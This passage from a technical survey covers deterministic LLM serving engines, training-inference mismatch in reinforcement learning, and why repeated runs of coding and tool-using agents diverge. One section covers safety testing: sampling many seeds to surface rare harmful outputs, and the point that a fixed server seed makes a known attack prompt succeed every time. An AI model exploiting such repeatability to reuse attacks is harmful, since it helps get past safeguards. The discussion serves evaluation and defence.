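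Suppose the fast pass proposes "the cat sat" and the check gives "the dog". The engine releases "the dog", drops "sat" and continues from "dog". Every check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. Even when all the tokens match, the engine must replace the fast pass's keys and values with those from the check, because they contain rounding errors that depend on the batch and could change which token wins a near-tie later in the text.

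The check works with standard kernels because most of them have position invariance, meaning a token gets the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size. Batch invariance is stricter because the result must also stay the same when the batch size changes. *CoRun* (2026) uses position invariance more directly by padding batches to a repeatable size.

Checking tokens in longer windows is more efficient per token, but a mismatch near the start wastes more work. The engine recomputed 6.81% of tokens with windows of 32 tokens and 46.41% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short windows from several requests in the same pass. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of the fully ordinary batch. Even when every request needed determinism, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads.

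The prototype's prefill and decode phases add numbers in different orders, so it can't reuse the KV cache from one turn of a conversation in the next. It therefore has to reprocess an agent's whole history at every model call.

### Testing the engine as a whole

Identical text across different batches doesn't prove that an engine is deterministic, because next-token scores can change without changing their order. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the complete scores bit for bit while varying the batch, the prompt chunk size, whether the engine processed a token during prefill or decode, and whether part of the prompt came from the cache.

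On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons with both the FlashAttention 3 and Triton attention libraries. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched in all 784 with FlashAttention 3, but with Triton only 3 of the 384 comparisons between prefill and decode matched. On Google's Gemma3-4B, both engines had mismatches in every category. The table shows how many comparisons matched for that model.

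| Engine and attention library | Batch | Prompt chunks | Prefill or decode | Cached prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

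Some of Gemma's layers attend only to recent tokens. Whether FlashAttention 3 masks the older ones depends on text lengths across the whole batch, and masking also changes how it splits up the computation. A long request from one user can therefore alter another user's scores. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so these mismatches fall outside what vLLM's developers have checked. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for a given use.

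An agent's earlier outputs return in its next prompt, so it matters whether prefill and decode produce the same bits. The engine can reuse the keys and values it computed for those outputs during decode, but if it has cleared them to free memory, it computes them again during prefill. If the two results differ, a memory shortage caused by other users could change the agent's next plan.

Qin and colleagues designed their engine, Vosti, so that they could prove it deterministic. It selects its kernels at startup and never changes them in response to traffic. Engines look up cached pages by a short code called a hash, but two different texts could share the same hash, so Vosti reuses a page only after comparing the actual tokens.

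The proof has two parts. The part about the engine treats each GPU operation as an unknown function of a single request's data and shows that scheduling and caching never change that data. It relies on the invariant that every stored key and value equals, bit for bit, what a fresh computation on the same tokens would give. This is true at the start because the cache is empty, and each step of the engine preserves it, so by induction it is always true.

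The part about the kernels compares two runs of the same kernel, such as one on a large batch and one on a single token. A program checks that the operations affecting the chosen token are the same, have the same inputs and happen in the same order. The check doesn't require a theory of rounding, because the same operation on the same numbers rounds the same way.

The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for an engine of 14,000 lines, and it assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' normal modes. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

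### Keeping the fast kernels

The SGLang and vLLM modes are slow largely because they allow only one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *DETENT* that many of the faster kernels are batch-invariant on their own. With those kernels, other people's requests affect the result only by changing which kernel and settings the engine chooses. Fixing the values that determine this choice, such as the number of pieces attention splits a text into, is therefore enough.

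Detent finds these values automatically. A developer writes the engine's selection rules as a small program, which Detent converts into a graph of how the values depend on each other. It then searches for the smallest set of values that, if held constant, blocks every path from the batch to the choice of kernel. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the graph has 8,076 values, and fixing three is enough. A tuner then tries the permitted settings on sample traffic, usually for 10 to 20 minutes, and picks the fastest. These settings stay constant while the server runs.

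On four H100 GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the normal engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for those engines' deterministic modes. The highest ratios came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two tests at loads each system could sustain, the deterministic modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent's speed also depends on how closely the traffic resembles the sample used to tune its settings. One workload of long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for that workload.

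Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with their own adaptation of LLM-42. When 2% of live chat requests needed determinism, LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's, although Detent made every request deterministic. For long documents processed offline, LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster when at most a fifth of requests needed determinism.

In the same paper, Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. In SGLang's normal mode, changing the load changed the text of the response on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. In deterministic mode, neither changed on any problem. Accuracy was 93.7% to 94.0% in normal mode and 93.6% in deterministic mode, where the model got the same 84 problems wrong at every load.

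### What has to stay fixed

Qin and colleagues define the guarantee precisely. Take two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, which includes the seed, on engines with the same configuration. The scores and tokens must then be bitwise identical at every position that both answers reach. The other requests, their order of arrival, the prompt chunks and the contents of the cache may all vary. The configuration and the request may not:

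| Must stay the same | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights and number format | Change the calculation itself |
| Engine version, kernels and settings | Change the order of addition |
| Type of GPU | Change how the hardware rounds |
| Number of GPUs and how they share the model | Change where the engine divides each sum |
| Prompt, including hidden instructions and dates | Give the model a different input |
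| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | Select different tokens from the same scores |

Qin and colleagues note that an engine would satisfy this definition if its scores were always zero or if it never finished an answer.

Researchers have removed one condition from the table. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each compute part of every large sum and then combine their totals, so two GPUs and four GPUs normally add in different orders. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* fixes one tree of additions for all layouts. With eight partial sums, the tree might be

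((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

Two GPUs can each compute one half, and four GPUs can each compute one pair. Both setups perform the same additions, so they produce the same bits.

Other requests' sampling settings can also affect a seeded answer. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode repeated seeded answers when all requests in the batch sampled the same way, but the answers changed in all 20 tests where another request used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

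### Training on the model's own answers

Much of the demand for engines with bitwise identical output comes from reinforcement learning. There, the model writes answers, called rollouts, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. On-policy methods assume that the model being trained is exactly the one that wrote the rollouts. In practice, a serving engine such as vLLM runs the model to produce the rollouts, and separate training software recomputes the probability of each token. Both use the same weights, but the probabilities differ because the kernels, the batches and the way work is split among GPUs differ.

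The errors add up over a long answer. Suppose the trainer's and the engine's log-probabilities differ by about 0.01 per token, with independent errors in both directions. Over 10,000 tokens, the total difference is typically 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the two probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about e ≈ 2.7.

*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* corrects for this mismatch statistically by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped so that a few extreme ratios can't dominate. Bitwise identical systems need no correction because every ratio is exactly 1.

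The evidence that matching bits between training and inference improves training is mixed. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes training Qwen3 1.7B on school mathematics with and without matching bits. With them, the model reached a higher reward in fewer steps, but the run was 2.4 times slower. In *IsoExec*, Jiang (2026) reduced the extra time to 25% for a model with 35 billion parameters but saw no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps.

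Matching bits may matter most when training is close to failing. Jiang relays a result from the AI hosting company Fireworks, in which a mismatch led the training method to discard about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with matching bits discarded none and remained stable. Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe known to collapse in BF16. In the ordinary run, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500, and the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, training was still stable at step 600, and the reward reached 0.843. Tiny numerical differences can therefore ruin training, but we can't tell how often from a recipe chosen because it collapses.

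A deterministic engine can also make the whole training run repeatable if the training software is deterministic too. LMSYS trained Qwen3-8B twice this way and got identical curves.

### One greedy answer or many samples

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic inference is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and the paper argues that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides the model's uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning and its rare dangerous outputs.

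Their safety argument is simple. Let q be the probability that one sampled answer to a prompt is harmful. If someone draws k independent samples, the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 1% and k = 16, this comes to about 15%. A tester who looks only at the greedy answer will probably record a risk of zero, because the most likely answer usually isn't the rare harmful one. The larger figure applies to users who can press a "regenerate" button and attackers who send the same request many times.

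Joshi and colleagues report that this happens on standard collections of attack prompts, where sampling turned up harmful answers that greedy decoding had missed. They make a similar case for reasoning, reporting that on three sets of problems, taking 16 samples instead of one greedy answer raised accuracy from 67% to 82% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and from 62% to 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. This is weak evidence, because the table's caption describes its values as "simulated". The comparison also counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers is correct, which helps a user only if they can tell which one is correct. The formula for harmful answers doesn't depend on these experiments and is enough to show that one greedy answer is a poor safety test.

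However, a deterministic engine doesn't have to use greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism as excluding sampling, while SGLang and vLLM both support sampling with a seed. SGLang gives each possible token i a random bonus and picks the token with the highest total:

total_i = z_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here z_i is the model's score and T the temperature, as before, and u_i is a number between 0 and 1 that the engine computes from the seed. The engine picks the same token every time it uses the same seed, and across many seeds it picks each token with the probability that the temperature formula gives.

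A tester can look for rare failures by running the same prompt with seeds 1 to 300. If 1% of answers are harmful, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. Because the engine is deterministic, anyone with the same configuration can then reproduce the harmful answer from its prompt and seed, which makes the failure easier to study.

In deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another, so a tester who wants to see different answers to the same prompt has to change the seed. Someone who sends the prompt 300 times without setting a seed will get the same answer every time and may take this as evidence that the model is safe.

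Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes a known attack more reliable. On a server that always uses the same seed, a prompt that produces a harmful answer once will produce it every time. An operator can avoid this by choosing and recording a new random seed for each request, so that answers vary but each one can still be reproduced.

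## Where repeated runs of an agent part ways

Most agents run on ordinary serving engines without a deterministic mode, and a single task can take dozens of model calls. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports how much results varied under these conditions when the same coding agents ran on the same tasks ten times.

### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

The tasks came from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The agent has to change the code to resolve each issue, and it succeeds if the result passes automated tests. The team used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training as a coding agent; and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which are programs that assemble the prompts, offer the tools and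 run the commands. The scaffolds were the team's own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it.

Each of the six combinations ran at the model's recommended temperature and again at temperature zero, making 12 settings. Ten runs of 500 tasks in each setting produced 60,000 trajectories, with about 31 tool calls each.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, for example, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with 31.6% in its worst run and 37.0% in its best. Running the models at temperature zero did not narrow the spread. The table gives the standard deviation of the score over ten runs, in percentage points.

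| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the apparent increases may be chance. But the values in the right-hand column are not clearly lower, so removing the random draws did not make these agents much more repeatable.

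This much variation makes it hard to tell whether a change to an agent has helped. Suppose two agents truly differ by δ and each one's score has standard deviation σ. To detect the difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, that is 9 runs for a difference of two points and 36 for a difference of one, which matches the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. A developer who runs an agent once with an old executor and once with a new one, and sees a two-point improvement, has learned very little.

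The overall score also hides most of the variation, because tasks that newly fail cancel out tasks that newly succeed. If task i succeeds with probability p_i, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). If the N tasks are independent, this probability averages 2Nσ² across them, where σ is the standard deviation of the overall score between runs. For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, this is 2 × 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.22. Two runs whose totals differ by a point or two may therefore disagree on about a fifth of the tasks.

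### One success in five, or five out of five

Two measures show this variation directly. The first, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, estimates the chance that all k succeed. If each of N tasks has m recorded attempts, c_i of which succeeded, then

pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ_i C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)

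where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a task that the agent solved in 7 of 10 runs, with k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the task contributes 21/252, or 8.3%, to pass^5. Every choice of five includes at least one success, since there were only three failures, so it contributes 100% to pass@5.

DeepSWE in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so it had both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%, so the agent reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5% on an average attempt, a pass@5 of 76.2%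 and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five patches and throw away the bad ones. If the agent acts on a live system on every run, its failures take effect too, so pass^5 is closer to what its owner needs to know.

The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points between one attempt and five, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. People choose that setting for repeatability, but the results still varied considerably between attempts.

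### The first different token

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at the model's recommended temperature of 1.0, and at token 56 at temperature zero (greedy decoding). For Qwen3-32B, lowering the temperature to zero moved it from token 9 to token 32. These trajectories run to many thousands of tokens, so even at temperature zero the runs typically split very near the beginning.

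A small difference between greedy runs can grow, as it did when Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django steps through the pages of a long list. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task. The scaffold ran the commands it received in both runs, so the difference in outcome came from the commands.

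The example doesn't prove that token 94 determined the outcome. Thousands of tokens followed it, with more near-ties, and perhaps either opening could have led to either result. Testing this would mean restarting the agent many times from each version of the text and comparing how often it succeeded.

*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a company's document-search system, looks for the first different action instead of the first different token. It lines up two runs that gave different answers and compares their searches and reasoning at each step. If the least similar pair of search queries scores below 0.40 on a measure of shared words, it labels the step a difference in content. This method ignores harmless rewording, but it too finds where the runs separated without showing why they ended differently.

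### What greedy decoding cost

Temperature zero lowered DeepSWE's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. Its scores varied as much as before, so greedy decoding didn't make it more predictable. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems, but they didn't test other explanations, such as greedy decoding trapping the model in repetition. Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero, so the effect depends on the model.

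It may seem odd that removing an obvious source of randomness leaves the spread unchanged. The reason is probably that a run needs only one early difference to go its own way. In an invented example, suppose that sampling alone would separate 99% of pairs of runs, rounding errors alone 90%, and caching alone 40%, all independently. With all three present, the share of pairs that separate is

1 − 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 99.94%

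Without sampling, it is still 1 − 0.10 × 0.60 = 94%. Fixing the rounding errors as well lowers it to 40%. The effect of removing one of the three sources depends on which others remain, so the sources don't have shares that add up to 100%.

This also limits what we can infer about causes from the 60,000 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature zero to the serving engines and the agents' environments, but they changed only the model, the scaffold and the temperature. They ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE on their own vLLM servers and reached Devstral-2 through Mistral's hosted service. Other requests in the batch, saved work from earlier requests and the tools could all have contributed.

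### Saved work from earlier requests

Most of an agent's prompt at each step repeats the prompt from the step before. With prefix caching, the server reuses the stored keys and values when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, and computes only the rest. In SyFI TraceLab, a collection of recorded coding-agent sessions from the University of Washington, about 96% of the prompt tokens in the Claude and Codex sessions came from the cache.

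The same records show that cache reuse depends on timing. The figure was 98% for steps that followed a tool result and 83% for steps that followed a message from the user, because a person may take so long to reply that the server has deleted its saved work and must repeat the calculation.

Runs with different cache settings should give the same answer, but they can add numbers in different orders. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya measured how often this matters on 80 episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In each episode, a model uses simulated software over several turns of conversation, which takes about ten requests to the model. The test changed only the cache setting. Decoding was greedy, the seed was constant, and the server handled one request at a time, so no other request could affect the batch.

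Patodiya tried ten configurations of models, weight formats and engines. Two ran on vLLM and eight on llama.cpp, an open-source engine that people often use to run models on their own computers. Many of the models had quantized weights, which are stored in fewer bits to save memory.

With caching off, all 800 repeated episodes, 80 in each configuration, matched the first run, as did the reported probabilities of all 277,280 tokens. With caching on, many episodes differed from the runs with caching off. For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, at least one token changed in 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and in 75.0% with four-bit weights.

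These first figures came from running the episodes in one order. Patodiya then repeated the comparison in ten random orders, with a fresh server for each run, and separately tested single mathematics questions. The table gives the share of cases in which reusing saved work changed the text.

| Weights, Qwen2.5-7B | Episodes, first test | Episodes, ten random orders | Single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
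| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| Eight-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| Four-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 41.5% |
| Three-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 48.0% |

With 16-bit weights, the difference between 3.5% of questions and 37.4% of episodes is about what we would expect from the length of an episode. If each of ten requests has a 3.5% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or 30%. The comparison is rough because the questions and episodes are different kinds of work. For four-bit weights, the same calculation gives over 99%, well above the measured 82.5%.

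Patodiya found that quantization increased the changes mostly by making the numerical differences larger, rather than by creating more near-ties between tokens. The share of tokens in a near-tie was about 0.6% in both the 16-bit and the four-bit model, but reusing saved work typically changed the gap between the two leading scores by 0.028 with 16-bit weights and by 0.16 with four-bit weights. Patodiya also expanded the four-bit weights into a 16-bit file, which kept the values nearly the same but made the server use its 16-bit kernels. The share of changed episodes fell to 33.4%, so most of the extra variation came from how llama.cpp calculates with compressed weights. Patodiya didn't test quantized weights on vLLM, so other engines may behave differently.

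### State that the request doesn't contain

Turning caching on or off alters the setup, so a difference between the two settings doesn't show that a run fails to repeat. But repeating the run with caching on and nothing else altered also changed 8.8% to 77.5% of episodes, depending on the configuration. Patodiya traced this to what the server had kept from earlier requests.

llama.cpp has a second cache, which stores whole conversations in the computer's main memory and is on by default. With Qwen2.5-7B at four bits, two successive runs differed in 31 of 80 episodes with this store on and in 1 of 80 with it off. The one exception was the very first episode, which found an empty cache on the first run and leftover work on the second.

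Patodiya also ran the same 80 episodes an extra time between the two runs, without prefix caching. This raised the number of changed episodes from 31 to 62 with the store on, but made no difference with it off. vLLM has no such store, but runs that shared a server still differed in 7, 8 and 22 of 80 episodes in three sessions. When each run had a fresh server, none of the 80 episodes differed.

In a further test, Patodiya put the cache into a known state before each question. The server answered 100 questions four times each, twice with saved work and twice without. In all three sessions for each of four weight formats, repeating a question with the same method always gave the same answer. But the two methods gave different answers to 2 of the 100 questions with 16-bit weights and to 60 with three-bit weights. When a fixed dummy prompt overwrote the cache before each episode, whole episodes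 run in three different orders also came out identical, across 205,472 tokens.

So the server was deterministic in Edwards's sense if the declared inputs include the contents of the cache. A customer can't declare those contents, because they aren't part of the request, and the response includes at most the number of tokens that came from the cache. An engineer who resends the exact prompt from a failed run may get a different plan even on an otherwise idle server.

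Some remedies add little time. Turning off llama.cpp's second store made an average request 5% slower, from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, and restarting the server between runs took 2.2 seconds. Either makes a repeated sequence of requests produce the same results, but under changing traffic the cache's contents still depend on earlier requests. Removing the difference between saved and recomputed work requires either an engine whose kernels produce the same bits in both cases or no prefix caching. Without prefix caching, the server recomputes every prompt from the beginning, which took 0.871 seconds for an average request.

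*Request Order Matters* (2026) describes a stronger form of the problem in engines that save more time by reusing earlier computation even where it doesn't quite fit the new prompt, and recomputing only some of the tokens. There too, earlier requests could change the answer to the same prompt. With the same amount of recomputation, fidelity was 89% to 93% when the recomputed tokens formed unbroken stretches of text and 38.6% when they were scattered.

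Text can change without becoming less accurate. On the mathematics questions, reusing saved work through caching corrected 13 answers and made 7 wrong, a difference compatible with chance. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) had compared cached and uncached calculation on similar questions with three other models. The text always diverged, and accuracy was higher with the cache in most conditions. The text also diverged in Patodiya's test, but the test didn't reproduce the accuracy advantage. On the agent episodes, the models succeeded too rarely, between 1.2% and 18.8% of the time, to tell whether caching helped or hurt.

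### Identical requests to hosted models

A customer of a hosted model can't reset the cache or keep other requests out of the batch, but can count how often the same request gets different results. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model writes a program that simulates an environment, based on observations of it. The researchers sent a byte-identical request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies each contained a different program. Of the 50 programs, 18 matched the true environment exactly, compared with 14 of 25 when the seed varied. These samples are too small to show whether the seed made any difference.

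Each of the 50 plans here is an entire program. A deterministic executor would run any of them the same way each time, including the 32 that were wrong.

Whole runs vary too. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) uses a search procedure that repeatedly calls a hosted model to improve its solutions. Eight runs with the same starting material and the same random seed for the search scored between 63.3 and 68.3 on 120 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.86. The search could not have caused this variation, so it came from the model's replies. Most of the variation affected entire runs, so averaging repeats within one run doesn't remove that part.

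In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), agents worked on the same set of database tasks three times at temperature zero. The standard deviation was 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.2 for GPT-4o. The paper attributes the variation to batching, load balancing and quantization at the provider, though the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

*Instability Floors* (2026) compares local and hosted models used as clinical agents. At temperature zero, measured instability fell to zero for three of four local models and to 0.027 for the fourth. For a hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, it was still 0.023. Greedy decoding can be enough to make runs repeatable on a lightly loaded local machine, as it was in Patodiya's runs without caching. But the hosted model was not one of those run locally, so it may simply have had more near-ties between candidate tokens.

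### Removing one suspect at a time

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of variation by elimination. They ran every test 30 times, across six kinds of task, 12 models and ten reasoning strategies, which are procedures for using the model, such as asking for one answer, taking a vote among several, or searching through a tree of partial solutions. On one question-answering task, the best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of paired runs, so comparing a single run of each would often have given the wrong ranking.

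They then changed four things in turn:

| Change | Average score | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, 0.35 or 0.7 | Hardly changed | No change |
| Clearer prompts and better parsers | Improved | No change |
| Perfect scoring of partial solutions | Improved | Fell |
| More reasoning effort | No consistent gain | No change |

The temperature result agrees with the coding runs. Potatmitis and colleagues say it rules out sampling as the main explanation, which slightly overstates the result. If rounding or the provider's servers can make runs diverge without sampling, the spread will look the same at temperatures of zero and 0.7, even if sampling causes most of the divergence at 0.7. The experiment does show that greedy decoding doesn't stop runs from diverging.

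The third change is closest to a deterministic executor. In some strategies, the model rates partial solutions and the search pursues the most promising ones, so a bad rating can send it in the wrong direction. In Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle where the goal is to make 24, a program can work out whether a position is solvable. Replacing the model's ratings with this program raised the scores and made them more consistent. But the program was always right as well as deterministic, so the experiment changed correctness and determinism together.

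Potatmitis and colleagues also broke down the variance in results for individual questions. About three quarters came from the benchmark, the model or strategy, the question, and combinations of these. Differences that shifted a whole run up or down accounted for only 1.2% of the variance when they compared strategies and 0.6% when they compared models. Roughly a quarter remained unexplained, and much of that probably came from individual questions switching between right and wrong from run to run. This would fit the coding agents, whose total scores moved by a few points while the results of many individual tasks changed.

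Some apparent variation between runs comes from the judge rather than the agent. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) measures the two separately. An agent based on Qwen3.7-Max attempted each of 43 programming assignments three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the patches. The scores for an assignment had an average standard deviation of 8.77 points across the three attempts. When Opus scored the same patches three times, the average standard deviation was 2.36 points. Judging therefore accounted for a small part of the variation in that study.

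*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use images and software tools, with GPT-5.4 playing the user. Standard deviations were below 1.3 points both when the entire conversation was repeated and when the same conversation was scored again. Because these numbers are so close, we can't tell from the score how much the agent itself varied.

### Holding the tools still

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) comes closest to directly testing a deterministic executor. The agents had ten simulated tools for email, calendars, contacts and similar work, and each tool always returned the same result for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, giving 1,140 runs. A typical task was to find an email from a company, look up a contact there and schedule a meeting.

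Yagubyan compared runs in two ways. The first looks only at the names of the tools and their order. For two runs it is

1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

If one run searches emails, looks up a contact and creates an event, and the other skips the contact lookup, the two sequences differ by one edit. The longer sequence has three calls, so the similarity is 0.67. The second measure compares the arguments at each step, such as names, dates and search terms. It divides the number of arguments that both calls share by the number that appear in either.

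Across repeated runs, agreement averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Agreement on arguments fell to 0.52 for vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, compared with 0.72 for other requests. The final messages to the user matched word for word in under 5% of cases.

Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% first differed in the first or second step. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could therefore watch just the first two tool calls. But the tasks were short. Even those Yagubyan classed as hard took three calls on average, so the first two steps make up most of a run. The coding agents made about 31 calls per task, so they are better evidence that runs diverge early.

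Overall, 77.1% of the runs were correct. The tools were deterministic, so the other 22.9% failed because of the models' tool calls or their later messages to the user. In the variance formula, the execution variance was zero and all the variation in outcome came from the plans.

Tasks on which a model used similar sequences of tools every time had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the others. Agreement on arguments had no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. It probably was for most of these tasks, since two emails can give the same news in different words. But an average over 19 tasks is weak evidence about the rare cases where such variation does serious harm. Hydari and Iqbal's two customer queries use the same tool and differ only in an argument, and a payment to the wrong account would differ from the correct payment in the same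 way.

The experiment also doesn't show how much variation live tools would have added, because it had no matching runs with real tools. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper, argues that the amount is large but doesn't measure it. It lists web pages that change between runs, varying replies from online services and leftover session data in several popular agent benchmarks. Outside benchmarks, companies deliberately show different visitors different pages or limit how often a program may send requests.

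### Seven sources and what is known about them

The table brings together the main sources of variation, the most direct evidence of their size, and what would hold each one fixed.

| Source | Evidence of its size | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Bjarnason and colleagues: removing it moved DeepSWE's first split from token 5 to token 56, with no smaller spread in scores | Greedy decoding, or a recorded seed on a deterministic engine |
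| Numerics | Yuan and colleagues: a standard deviation of up to 9.15 points on 30 problems when hardware and batch size changed | Batch-invariant kernels, with the same software and type of GPU |
| Cache | *Same Request, Different Answer*: changed text in 36.2% of episodes at 16 bits and 75.0% at four | No prefix caching, a reset before each run, or kernels that give the same bits with and without saved work |
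| Model updates | None of these studies measures it | A saved copy of the weights, or a provider that keeps old versions unchanged |
| Tools | No measurement; *Grounded Scaling* gives examples | Simulated tools, snapshots or recorded results |
| Clock | Cooper and colleagues: a new date in the prompt changed the text for up to 37.6% of problems | A fixed date in the prompt and a simulated clock |
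| Users | Ma and colleagues: under 1.3 points for the user and the agent together | A script or recorded replies |

The figures can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models and tasks, and some count changed texts while others measure scores. A source of variation that changes most of the texts may hardly affect the average score.

The remedies can also stop working when the hardware or software changes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that a new GPU or a new version of the engine can change the model's answers, so asking the model again is a valid test only if both stay fixed. It recommends first measuring how much the results vary when nothing has been deliberately changed, then disregarding any effect smaller than that.

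None of these experiments measures sampling, numerics and caching together in one agent. Bjarnason and colleagues changed the temperature but not the batching or the cache. Patodiya changed the cache but used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so the result doesn't show what caching adds on a busy server. Yagubyan kept the tools fixed, but the models sampled on the providers' ordinary servers. No one has compared the effects of live tools, model updates or real users with those of sampling, numerics or caching on the same tasks.

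Subtracting one study's figure from another's can't isolate the effect of one source of variation, because that effect depends on which other sources are present. Measuring it would take an experiment that switches the sources on and off in combination. Seven sources have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and running each of 500 coding tasks ten times per combination would take 640,000 trajectories, more than ten times as many as Bjarnason and colleagues collected. Testing only sampling, numerics and caching would take eight combinations and 40,000 trajectories, fewer than that team has already collected.

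## What deterministic threads and recorded agent plans show about repeatability

Programmers faced a similar problem with multithreaded programs long before language models. By the early 2010s, researchers could make such programs run exactly the same way each time, but disagreed about how much this improved reliability.

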